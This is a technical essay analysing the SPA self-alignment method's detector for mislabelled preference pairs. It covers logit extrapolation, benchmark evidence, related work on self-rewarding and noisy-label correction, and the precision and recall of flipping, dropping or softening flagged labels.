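Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the term $\log C(x)$, and it cancels in the margin. The new margin is

$$\tilde m = (1+\lambda)\,m$$

With $\lambda = 1/2$, margins of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 become −0.3, 0.15 and 0.6. The pairs keep their order, so the lowest 10% are the same pairs. An exact imitation of a more strongly aligned model, in SPA's sense, would therefore flag the same labels as the simpler version. If the weaker strength $\beta/(1+\lambda)$ also replaced $\beta$ in the implicit reward, the factor of $1+\lambda$ would cancel and the margins wouldn't change.

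The token-by-token version does change the order. At position $t$ in a response, the softmax divides by its own normalising factor:

$$C_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^{1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{-\lambda}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next, given the prompt and the response so far. The quantity $D_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log C_t$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the Rényi divergence of order $1+\lambda$. It is zero if both models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Write $D_w$ for its sum along the response labelled better, and $D_l$ for its sum along the other. The two responses contain different words, so their sums differ and no longer cancel:

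$$\tilde m = (1+\lambda)\,m - \beta\lambda\,(D_w - D_l)$$

SPA's first round uses $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. With these values, a pair with a margin of 0.20 and equal divergences gets a new margin of 0.30. A second pair with a margin of 0.30 gets a new margin of $0.45 - 0.05\,(D_w - D_l)$. The second pair starts with the larger margin but falls below the first if $D_w - D_l$ exceeds 3.

SPA halves $\lambda$ every round, so the divergences have to differ by more and more to overturn the same lead:

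| Round | $\lambda$ | Strength of the imitated model, $\beta/(1+\lambda)$ | $D_w - D_l$ needed to overturn a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.067 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.080 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.089 | 9 |

Kim and colleagues don't report the divergences, so it is unclear whether differences of this size are common in SPA. In the example with "Michigan" and "Stanford", the divergence at that word is 0.03. Many words are almost determined by the ones before them, and at those words both models give nearly the same probabilities, so the divergence is close to zero. If the average were 0.02 per token, a 300-token answer would accumulate 6 and a 150-token answer would accumulate 3. That difference would be just at the limit for overturning the lead in the first round and too small to overturn the same lead in later rounds.

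The effect should also be weakest early in a round. When the current model has changed little, the margin grows roughly in proportion to the change, while the divergence grows with the square of the change. If the probability of "Stanford" had risen only from 50% to 55%, the divergence would be 0.0075, a quarter of its value at 60%. Even late in a round, extrapolation changes a pair's flag only if it moves the pair across the 10% threshold, so most pairs with clearly high or low margins keep their status.

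Every token adds to the divergence, so longer answers will usually have a larger sum. The extra term therefore tends to lower the margin when the longer answer is labeled better. This could happen to help if the labeller is biased towards length, because SPA would flag somewhat more of the labels that favor long answers. But it would also lower the margin when the longer answer really is better. The term measures how much the model's predictions have changed along a response, including its predictions for words that don't appear in the response. It contains no new information about which response people would prefer.

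According to the theory behind extrapolation, the extrapolated model resembles a more strongly aligned one, but in the exact theory, extrapolating doesn't change which labels are flagged. All the reordering comes from the token-by-token approximation, so extrapolation has less effect as the approximation improves. Kim and colleagues report higher AlpacaEval win rates with the extrapolated detector than with the simpler one. By this derivation, the improvement must come from the divergence term or from chance differences between training runs.

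A model retrained with a weaker pull toward the reference model could rank pairs differently, so it might flag wrong labels more accurately. But an extrapolated model can't reproduce what the retrained model would have learned, because it only combines the predictions of two existing models.

### What the detector measures during a round

At the first step of a round, every margin is zero and both models have the same logits. The extrapolated logits, $(1+\lambda)h - \lambda h$, therefore equal $h$, so the imitated "more strongly aligned" model is the same as the labeller. Flags would be meaningless at this stage, so SPA trains on ordinary labels for the first 20% of each round's steps before it switches the detector on.

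SPA trains on pairs without checking their labels during the warm-up. In the first round, the warm-up lasts 50 steps and uses 1,600 of the 8,000 pairs. SPA makes only one pass through the data, so it never checks these pairs later. Over all three rounds, 11,600 of the 58,000 pairs go unchecked. SPA flags about 10% of the rest, or some 4,600 labels, which is 8% of the total.

SPA makes only one pass over the data and scores each pair before the model has trained on it, so the model can't have memorized the label. High confidence in a label therefore means that the model would have predicted it from the other pairs it has seen. Han and colleagues trained for 200 passes and had to start dropping doubtful images before their networks memorized them.

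However, the labels on those other pairs come from the same labeller, and Li and colleagues show how a warm-up can fail in such a situation. Their warm-up worked well when the wrong labels were spread uniformly at random. When the errors followed a pattern, with images of one class given the label of a similar class, the network quickly learned the errors too. It became so confident that nearly all its losses were close to zero and no longer separated clean labels from noisy ones, so the researchers had to add a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up. SPA has no such penalty, though one pass at a low learning rate probably leaves its model far less overconfident than Li and colleagues' network was after several passes over the same images. Learning the pattern is harder to avoid, because the model can do so without memorizing any single pair.

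How the detector responds to a pattern depends on what it compares. SPA labels and checks the same two responses with different scores. Write $\pi_{\text{init}}$ for the initial model and $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ for the previous round's model, which is both the labeller and the reference model for training. The two scores for a response $y$ are

$$\text{labelling: } \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad \text{detection: } \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y \mid x)}$$

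The labelling score covers what the model has learned from the seed data onward, while the detection score, before extrapolation, covers only what it has learned from the current round's labels. The detection score therefore measures how well a label fits the pattern of the other labels in that round, and doesn't repeat the labeller's judgment.

This can expose isolated labelling errors. Suppose the labeller usually favors accurate biographies, but a few unusual tokens gave one inaccurate biography a higher reward. The model would learn the general pattern from training on many other biographies, and would probably give the wrong label low confidence. SPA could then flag that label even though the labeller had given it high confidence.

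The same comparison works badly when the labels are wrong in a consistent way. If most of a round's labels favor the longer answer, the model learns during the warm-up to raise the probability of long answers. The wrong label on the Larry Page pair then matches what the model has learned and gets a high confidence. The correct label, which favors the short answer, would be more likely to end up in the lowest 10%.

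## Whether stronger alignment brings better preference predictions

SPA's detector relies on the premise that a model optimised further towards the same reward predicts preferences better than the model that produced the labels (premise 1). Kim and colleagues support this mainly with benchmark scores. These scores measure the quality of the answers a model writes, but the detector has to rank two existing answers. Training can improve either ability without the other, so good scores are only indirect evidence for the premise.

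### What SPA's benchmark scores measure

Besides AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates against GPT-4 on 805 prompts, Kim and colleagues used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades answers in multi-turn conversations on a ten-point scale. They obtained these scores with Mistral-7B:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.72% | 7.58% | 6.34 |
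| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 7.68% | 9.03% | 6.81 |
| SPA without a detector | 19.91% | 14.41% | 6.86 |
| SPA with the simpler detector | 19.94% | 14.70% | 7.09 |
| SPA with the extrapolated detector | 21.13% | 15.39% | 6.94 |

The full method nearly triples the win rate of DPO on the seed data, from 7.68% to 21.13%. But SPA reaches 19.91% without any detector, so about 91% of the gain (85% after the correction for length) comes from training on self-labelled pairs. Self-labelling clearly improves answers. Even without a detector, SPA beats a version of Mistral-7B that Kim and colleagues trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, which won 10.03% of comparisons, or 11.75% after the correction.

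The simpler detector adds almost nothing to the win rate. Extrapolation then adds 1.19 points, or 0.69 after correcting for length, but the MT-Bench score falls from 7.09 to 6.94. If extrapolation found many more wrong labels, one would expect both scores to rise.

Kim and colleagues ran SPA for two rounds from three different random samples of seed data, which gives a sense of how much the results vary by chance. The length-corrected win rates were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%, a spread of 2.6 points, almost four times what extrapolation adds. The uncorrected win rate varied much less, from 19.74% to 20.06%, so extrapolation's gain of 1.19 points is larger than the spread over seed sets. This is probably the best evidence that the extrapolated detector does something useful.

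It's still fairly weak evidence. The judge's bias toward long answers affects the uncorrected win rate most, and SPA makes answers longer. The test is also imprecise because it has only 805 prompts. If every comparison were simply a win or a loss, a win rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of this error, but Kim and colleagues report only one score for each version of the detector, and they didn't compare the detectors again with other seed sets.

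The whole method also raised win rates on stronger models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 25.39% after DPO on the seed data to 34.84% after SPA. Most of that gain disappears after correcting for length, which leaves a rise from 24.17% to 25.03%. With Phi-3, which has 14 billion parameters, the length-corrected rate rose from 27.70% to 28.77%.

Kim and colleagues never measure how many of the flagged labels were wrong. They could have used GPT-4 to judge a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs, since the seed labels express GPT-4's preferences. They could also have tested premise 1 without new labels, because UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments for the 58,000 prompts that SPA uses without labels. The test would check whether the extrapolated model ranks the response pairs for those prompts more accurately than the labeller does. It would be imperfect because the responses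 come from other models, but it would measure ranking directly.

### Better answers from the same ranking

A simple example shows how answers can improve while ranking stays the same. Suppose a model can give one good and one bad answer to every prompt, and initially writes each half the time. Its implicit reward ranks the two correctly on 70% of prompts, always with a difference of 0.1, and $\beta$ is also 0.1. In the exact solution, the answer with the higher reward then becomes $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7, times as probable as the other:

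| Pull towards the reference model | Model writes the answer with the higher reward | Good answers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| $\beta/1.5$ | 82% | 63% | 70% |
| $\beta/2$ | 88% | 65% | 70% |

The model writes better answers as the pull weakens, because it follows its reward more consistently and the reward is right more often than not. But it doesn't learn anything about which answers are better, so a detector built on the last model would rank every pair exactly as one built on the first would, even though a judge would see the answers steadily improve.

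One of SPA's experiments may be an example of this. Kim and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct with no preference labels and measured its implicit reward against the base model. The length-corrected win rate still rose from 10.14% to 11.59%.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, report larger gains from extrapolation. Their method, ExPO, extrapolates a model's weights instead of its logits:

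$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1+\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{initial}}$$

If the weights have changed little, the logits change roughly in proportion, so ExPO's extrapolation resembles SPA's formula. Without further training, ExPO raised the length-corrected win rate of all twelve open models tested by 0.3 to 4.5 points. In a controlled experiment, it raised the score of a model trained on 20% of UltraFeedback from 12.9% to 21.3%, and that of a model trained on all of it from 17.3% to 20.2%.

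Zheng and colleagues argue that alignment training usually stops short of the best point, so another step in the same direction should help. This is plausible, but it depends on the direction being right. For the model trained on 40% of the data, extrapolation gained only 2.0 points, and even a small step made answers much longer. They suspect that this model had learned length as a shortcut, which extrapolation then amplified. They also used outside information about preferences to decide how far to extrapolate, choosing each model's $\lambda$ by scoring its answers with a separate reward model. SPA has no such check on its $\lambda$. Their experiments tested the answers that extrapolated models write, so they don't show whether these models rank pairs better.

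A model can also get better at ranking answers without getting better at writing them. Razin and colleagues trained a model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the better route visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the model couldn't write a single correct route. This can happen because the implicit reward measures how much a route's probability has changed. With $\beta = 0.1$, a correct route scores one point above a wrong one when its probability relative to the wrong one has grown by a factor of about 22,000. If the correct route's probability started at one in a trillion, it is still negligible after that increase.

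### When optimisation goes too far

In the example with two answers, weakening the pull never does harm because the model has only two ordinary answers. A real model can write an enormous number of responses, and its reward is much too high for some of them, which become more probable as the pull weakens.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on its labels and then optimised against the second model. They found that too much optimisation can make answers worse by the gold model's standard, an effect called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same effect without a separate reward model, in DPO and two related methods, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

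These results are about answers, so they don't directly refute premise 1. In the exact solution, neither moderate optimisation nor over-optimisation changes the ranking of any given pair. But the results mean that a more strongly aligned model isn't generally better. They also make it risky to infer the detector's accuracy from benchmark scores, since the same reward can produce good answers at one alignment strength and bad ones at another.

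### Judging accuracy over rounds of self-training

A method in which the model grades its own answers provides more direct evidence for the premise. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters grade answers by writing a short justification and a score out of five. The model then trained with DPO on its best- and worst-scored answers. After each round, they measured how often its scores ranked two responses in the same order as people had:

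| Model | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers only | 65.1% | |
| Round 1: also fine-tuned on examples of judging | 78.7% | 9.94% |
| Round 2: trained on its own labels | 80.4% | 15.38% |
| Round 3: trained on its own labels again | 81.7% | 20.44% |

Judging accuracy rose with further preference training, as premise 1 predicts. But two rounds of self-training added only 3.0 points, while the win rate doubled. Training on the 1,630 examples of judging added 13.6 points, and Yuan and colleagues had kept only examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. The gain from self-training could also be partly due to chance, since the test set had only 541 examples.

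*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the method by training the model on its judgments as well as its answers. In the second round, the model's agreement with GPT-4 was up to 12 points higher than that of a model trained with ordinary self-rewarding. Its agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but the improvement didn't last. The paper attributes this to the model's responses drifting away from the human-written ones in the test. A model can therefore get better at predicting GPT-4's preferences without a lasting improvement at predicting people's.

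It's unclear how much of this carries over to SPA, which ranks answers by implicit reward and never asks the model for a verdict. The two ways of judging can behave quite differently even in the same model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had Mistral-7B-Instruct write four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Prompting the model to grade them gave only about 3,000 usable pairs per round, since different answers can get the same score. Implicit rewards almost never tie because they are sums of many log-probabilities. A written verdict also depends on the model's ability to follow instructions and reason about an answer, which further training may improve without improving the implicit reward.

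### Finding flipped labels with an aligned model

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, tested whether alignment helps a model find wrong labels. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in existing datasets at random and used a separate model, the surrogate, to find them. Their method, PerpCorrect, scores each pair by the difference

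$$d = \log \mathrm{PPL}(y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(y_l)$$

where $\log \mathrm{PPL}$, the logarithm of the perplexity, is the average negative log-probability per token, counting the prompt as well as the response. A positive $d$ means that the surrogate finds the response labelled worse more probable per token, which suggests a wrong label. The method has four steps:

1. The surrogate trains with DPO on about 50 pairs with trusted labels.
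2. It computes $d$ for every pair in the noisy dataset, and PerpCorrect fits two bell curves to the values, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones.
3. The pairs with the most extreme values join the surrogate's training set, with the labels flipped where $d$ is very high. The surrogate trains again, and the number of added pairs grows by 2% of the dataset in each cycle.
4. After several cycles, PerpCorrect flips the labels that lie on the wrong side of the point where the two curves cross.

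Flipping a label changes the sign of $d$, so with random flips the curve for wrong labels is a mirror image of the curve for correct ones. The distance between them therefore depends on how well the surrogate ranks the original pairs. If the curve for correct labels is centred one standard deviation below zero, the surrogate ranks 84% of pairs correctly. If it is centred at zero, the two curves coincide and the surrogate ranks pairs no better than chance.

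Kong and colleagues' density plots for a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped show a single curve centred near zero before alignment, two curves with a large overlap after training on the trusted pairs, and two clearly separate curves after further cycles. They don't give the share of wrong labels found at each stage, but they do report how well a model performs after training on the corrected data. On Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic-HH, with 40% of labels flipped, what they call reward accuracy was 94.9% for DPO with PerpCorrect, 90.5% for robust DPO and 53.2% for ordinary DPO. On OASST1, a harder dataset of conversations, a different model scored 68.5%, 45.2% and 52.4% with the same three methods, in that order.

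These results support the idea that an aligned model can find errors that an unaligned one can't. But the surrogate had trusted labels from outside the noisy dataset, which SPA's detector lacks. With 40% of labels flipped on Golden HH, final accuracy rose from 81.4% with 10 trusted pairs to 94.2% with 30 and 96.0% with 200.

General alignment seems to help much less. Kong and colleagues also computed the average $d$ for 14 existing models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. On Anthropic-HH, it was −0.133 for the base version of Llama-2-7B and −0.139 for the chat version, which had gone through preference training. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, the averages were +0.051 and +0.063, so both versions tended to favor the wrong response, the chat version slightly more. Preference training made little difference to these averages, though they don't measure how many pairs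 a model ranks correctly. The surrogate probably improved because it trained on the preferences it later had to predict.

The later cycles of PerpCorrect are closer to SPA. After correction, every added pair has the label that the surrogate prefers, so the surrogate is training on its own labels, and the curves still moved apart. However, PerpCorrect adds only the most extreme pairs, on which the surrogate is most likely to be right. The dataset's label agrees with the surrogate on most of these pairs, and it is independent evidence because the flips are random. The trusted pairs also stay in the training set. SPA's rounds label every pair, have no second source of labels and do not reuse the seed data.

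### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that preference training does little to improve how models rank responses. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and a DPO-trained Mistral-7B, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one validation set, four such models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% when probabilities were averaged per token. With perfect optimisation, the same models would typically have ranked at least 93% correctly without the averaging.

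The reason lies in the reference model. Write $c$ for the reference model's lead in the wrong direction:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The DPO margin is then

$$m = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] + \beta c$$

The trained model gives $y_w$ the higher probability only if the bracket is positive, which requires $m > \beta c$. In the earlier example of the two Larry Page answers, the reference model gives the long answer a log-probability of −120 and the short one −80. For a label that favors the long answer, $c$ is 40, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin has to exceed 4. The model must therefore give the label a probability above 98% before it ranks the long answer higher. But DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows, so training usually stops long before that. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained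 a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrong by the point of lowest validation loss.

This is less of a problem for SPA than it seems, because SPA doesn't rank by raw probability. Its implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so a pair counts as correctly ranked whenever $m$ is above zero. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note this difference, but they prefer raw probabilities because people use the model to generate text, and the model samples from those probabilities.

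The difference also affects premise 1. Suppose a share $p^*$ of people prefer $y_w$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that a perfectly optimised model satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

If 70% prefer $y_w$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last term is 8.5, so training corrects the ranking by raw probability when $c$ is below 8.5. With the pull 1.5 times weaker, as in SPA's first round, the limit rises to 12.7. By raw probability, then, a more strongly aligned model ranks more pairs correctly because it overrides more of the reference model's biases. The implicit reward removes those biases, so it ranks all of these pairs correctly at either strength. Premise 1 can therefore be true for raw probabilities without giving SPA's detector an advantage.

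Chen, Malladi and colleagues also compared ranking with answer quality during training. Early on, ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, though they tested this on only one model and one dataset. The opposite happens in the example with two answers, where the answers improve but the ranking doesn't. A benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate how well a model ranks answers.

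### New wording and new data

A model can become more confident in the labels of its training pairs without ranking new pairs any better. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified implicit reward, with single-token responses and fixed internal representations. As training continues, the loss on the training pairs approaches zero, so the model becomes almost fully confident in their labels. But accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs whose responses never appeared in training. An explicit reward model can do better under the same conditions because it scores representations instead of tokens.

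Real responses share many tokens, so this result is an extreme case, but ordinary language models did even worse in an experiment. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. The explicit reward models ranked all the original and paraphrased sentences correctly. The implicit rewards ranked all the originals correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrases, so training had mostly reversed the preference for other wordings. In such a case, optimising further towards the same labels would probably make the model more confident in the wrong rankings.

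SPA may avoid the worst of this, since each round's responses come from a model that has changed only moderately since the last round, and they should share much of their wording. But there is a conflict in the evidence about whether implicit rewards remain good labellers over several rounds:

| | Labels from implicit reward | Labels from explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral-7B, three rounds | 15.39% | 11.87% |
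| Lin and colleagues, Gemma-2B, two rounds | 11.13% | 13.86% |

The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPA's figure includes the effect of its detector. In a separate second-round comparison without a detector, implicit labels still scored higher, at 15.08% against 13.57%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the trained model's answers change, while SPA updates its labeller every round. Lin and colleagues conclude the opposite, that explicit reward models handle changing answers better.

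Differences in the labellers could explain the conflict. Lin and colleagues trained both of their labellers on UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues used PairRM, an existing reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs, far more than SPA's 2,000 seed pairs. But two thirds of PairRM's pairs came from a summarisation dataset and Anthropic-HH, so much of its data was of a different kind from SPA's. Lin and colleagues' comparison is the fairer test of the two kinds of reward because it keeps the training data the same, while Kim and colleagues' is closer to a developer's choice between a ready-made reward model and a few thousand suitable labels.

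These experiments mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 14 billion parameters apart from a few larger ones in the work on ExPO and self-rewarding. Current models may well rank pairs more accurately. But the algebra doesn't depend on a model's size, so a better model's advantage would have to come from a better reward, which weakening the pull doesn't provide.

### When further optimisation improves ranking

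Whether more training improves ranking depends on what the model can still learn from the labels. A model that has seen only part of a good dataset, or has barely begun to fit it, should rank pairs better after more training. SPA's results with different amounts of seed data are consistent with this. After two rounds on the same prompts, the length-corrected win rate was 10.4% with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels, 12.4% with 1.7%, 16.2% with 3.3% and 18.5% with 10%. Win rate measures the quality of a model's answers rather than how well it ranks pairs, but the models with more GPT-4 labels had probably also learned GPT-4's preferences more accurately.

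Self-made labels can also help if their errors are isolated, like the single mislabelled biography in the earlier example. A model that learns the general preference and ignores such errors would rank pairs better than the labeller. This is the most plausible argument for premise 1 in SPA. The model must be trained on many pairs, because the improvement comes from combining their labels.

In the opposite case, the labels only repeat what the model already prefers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding in which the reward of a response is simply its log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$. Putting this reward into the exact solution from earlier, with the current model as the reference, gives

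$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares the probabilities. If one answer had 60% and the other 40%, they now have 69% and 31%. Further rounds widen the gap but never change the order, so if the wrong answer was more probable at the start, it becomes even more probable.

Real SPA training lies between these cases. It uses labels instead of exact rewards, and the model has to generalise across prompts, so its rankings can get better or worse. The extrapolation step is much closer to the second case, because it adds no labels and, in its exact form, preserves the order of every pair.

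A developer could tell the cases apart by testing the stronger model on trusted pairs that neither model has trained on. If further training raises both its accuracy and its confidence on these pairs, it has learned something about the target. If only its confidence rises, it is no better at detecting wrong labels.

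## What a detector's accuracy and overlap with the labeller imply

Suppose that, in a test on trusted pairs, the detector ranks 80% correctly and the labeller 70%. Premise 1 is then true. Whether the detector exposes the wrong labels (premise 2) and whether acting on its flags improves the data (premise 3) also depend on how often both models are wrong about the same pair. We can work out how with elementary probability if we assume for now that every pair has one better response and that the detector flags a label whenever it ranks the two responses in the opposite order.

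### Wrong labels caught and missed

Let $a$ be the probability that the labeller is right about a pair, $d$ the probability that the detector is right, and $w$ the probability that both are wrong. With only two responses to choose from, two models that are both wrong favor the same response, so a shared error never produces a flag. There are four cases:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
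| Labeller right | $a+d-1+w$ (no flag) | $1-d-w$ (false alarm) |
| Labeller wrong | $1-a-w$ (error caught) | $w$ (shared error, no flag) |

The labeller is wrong on a share $1-a$ of pairs, and subtracting the shared errors leaves the ones that the detector catches. The false alarms follow in the same way from the detector's errors. Therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1-a-w}{2-a-d-2w}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1-a-w}{1-a}$$

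For $a = 0.70$ and $d = 0.80$, the results depend heavily on the overlap:

| Both wrong, $w$ | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (independent errors) | 24% | 14% | 63% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 5% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

In the last row, the labeller makes every mistake that the detector makes, so all the flags are correct, but two thirds of the wrong labels stay in the data. A developer who checked a sample of flagged labels would find no false alarms and might conclude that the detector works well. To find the missed errors, the developer would have to check a sample of labels without flags.

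Precision rises with overlap here because each additional shared error removes one correct flag and one false alarm. There are fewer false alarms, so they fall by a larger proportion. Precision is above 50% exactly when $d$ exceeds $a$, whatever the overlap. Premise 1 therefore guarantees that most flags are right, but it guarantees very little about recall.

### What agreement reveals without trusted labels

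We can measure how often two models agree without knowing which of them is right. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, examines how much such agreement rates reveal. For two models, the agreement rate is $a+d-1+2w$, which is one equation with three unknowns. A detector that disagrees with 10% of labels could be the one in the last row above, or it could be a 95% accurate detector checking a 95% accurate labeller with no shared errors, which gives 100% recall and 50% precision. Rare disagreement can mean that the labels are good or that the two models make the same mistakes.

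A third model helps if all three make independent errors and beat chance. Write $g_{12}$ for the agreement rate between models 1 and 2, and so on. The accuracy of model 1 then satisfies

$$2a-1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose the example also includes a third model that is 75% accurate. If all errors are independent, the labeller agrees with the detector on 62% of pairs and with the third model on 60%, and the detector and third model agree on 65%. The formula then correctly gives 70% accuracy for the labeller. If the labeller and detector are instead both wrong on 15% of pairs, while the third model's errors stay independent of theirs, the agreement between labeller and detector rises to 80%. The formula then overestimates both accuracies, giving 82% for the labeller and 97% for the detector.

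Platanios and colleagues also propose a method for dependent errors. It picks the least dependent set of error rates that fits the observed agreement. On two real datasets, its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. But minimal dependence is probably a bad assumption for a detector trained from the labeller.

### Flipping, dropping and softening

If a developer flips every flagged label, each pair ends up with the detector's label. The accuracy of the data is then $d$ regardless of the overlap, so flipping helps only if $d$ exceeds $a$.

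Dropping the flagged pairs leaves those on which the two models agree. Their labels have accuracy

$$\frac{a+d-1+w}{a+d-1+2w}$$

Dropping labels also shrinks the dataset, so accuracy alone doesn't show which treatment is better. The estimate by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for robust DPO allows a rough comparison, in which $n$ labels with a random error rate $\epsilon$ are worth about $n(1-2\epsilon)^2$ clean ones. By this measure, 10,000 untreated labels at 70% accuracy are worth 1,600 clean labels, and flipping raises this to 3,600.

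| $w$ | Accuracy after flipping | Accuracy after dropping | Pairs kept after dropping | Worth of the kept pairs, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 80% | 90% | 62% | 4,000 |
| 0.15 | 80% | 81% | 80% | 3,100 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 78% | 90% | 2,800 |

Dropping labels works better than flipping them when the errors are independent, and flipping works better when the overlap is large. The measure overstates the benefit of both treatments, especially in the lower rows, because it assumes that the remaining errors are random, whereas errors that two models share probably follow a pattern.

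Dropping flagged pairs can help even if the detector is less accurate than the labeller. With $d = 0.60$ and independent errors, $w = 0.12$, and the detector flags 60% of the wrong labels and 40% of the right ones. Flipping the flagged labels would lower accuracy from 70% to 60%, while dropping the pairs raises it to 78%. In general, dropping raises accuracy whenever wrong labels are flagged more often than right ones, which is true of any detector that beats chance if the errors are independent. But only 54% of the pairs remain, equivalent to about 1,700 clean labels, hardly more than the 1,600 before. If the same detector shared all of the labeller's errors, every flag would be a false alarm and dropping would lower accuracy to 67%.

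Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) found the favorable case with images in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. They trained a model on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, after randomising some labels to protect privacy, and then kept only the images on which the model's prediction matched the given label. The given labels were 68.1% accurate and the predictions 66.5%, but the labels on which they agreed were 94.8% accurate. Retraining on this 56% of the data raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 59.5%. Preference data would benefit less, because two wrong labels always match when there are only two responses to choose from, but seldom match when there are 100 classes. If a labeller and a detector had the same two accuracies and made independent errors, the preference labels on which they agreed would be only 81% accurate.

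A filter doesn't have to be very good to be useful. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, then trained new models on its answers. Without a filter, a new model trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the original training data, was still worse than the first. A filter that kept all the correct answers had to remove only about half of the wrong ones for the new model to beat the first.

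Feng and colleagues also found that a model that is better at a task can be worse at selecting training data for it. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama-2 or a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected the ones to train on by keeping those to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but training on its selection worked only about as well as training on a random one, and training on Llama-2's selection worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 selected summaries that were easy to learn from. That is a different benefit from catching errors, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector's overlap with the labeller is harmless.

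Softening has the lowest bar. If training can't tell the flagged labels apart, the best target for them is the share that are right. SPA replaces a target of 100% with 90%, which is closer to that share whenever fewer than 95% of the flagged labels are right. The three treatments therefore need very different levels of precision:

| Treatment | Share of flagged labels that must be wrong for it to help |
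|---|---|
| Softening to 0.9 | More than 5% |
| Dropping the pair | More than the error rate of all labels (30% in the example) |
| Flipping the label | More than 50% |

These conditions hold for any way of choosing which labels to flag. Random flags would easily meet the first condition, since 30% of labels are wrong in the example. Softening the flagged labels does little, even with a good detector. With independent errors, only 37% of the flagged labels in the main example are right, so a target of 90% still favours the response that is probably worse.

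### What dropping hard pairs costs

Some of the dropped pairs are false alarms, where the label is right and the detector is wrong. In the main example, these make up 14% of the data when errors are independent. Dropping them removes the pairs that could have corrected a model with the detector's preferences.

Evidence is mixed on whether such pairs are worth keeping. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) compared ordinary DPO with DPO on easy examples only, measuring difficulty by loss on held-out data. Leaving out the difficult examples improved results for all four models and both datasets. The benefit was larger on a version of UltraFeedback known to contain mislabelled pairs than on a cleaner dataset, so part of the benefit probably came from removing wrong labels.

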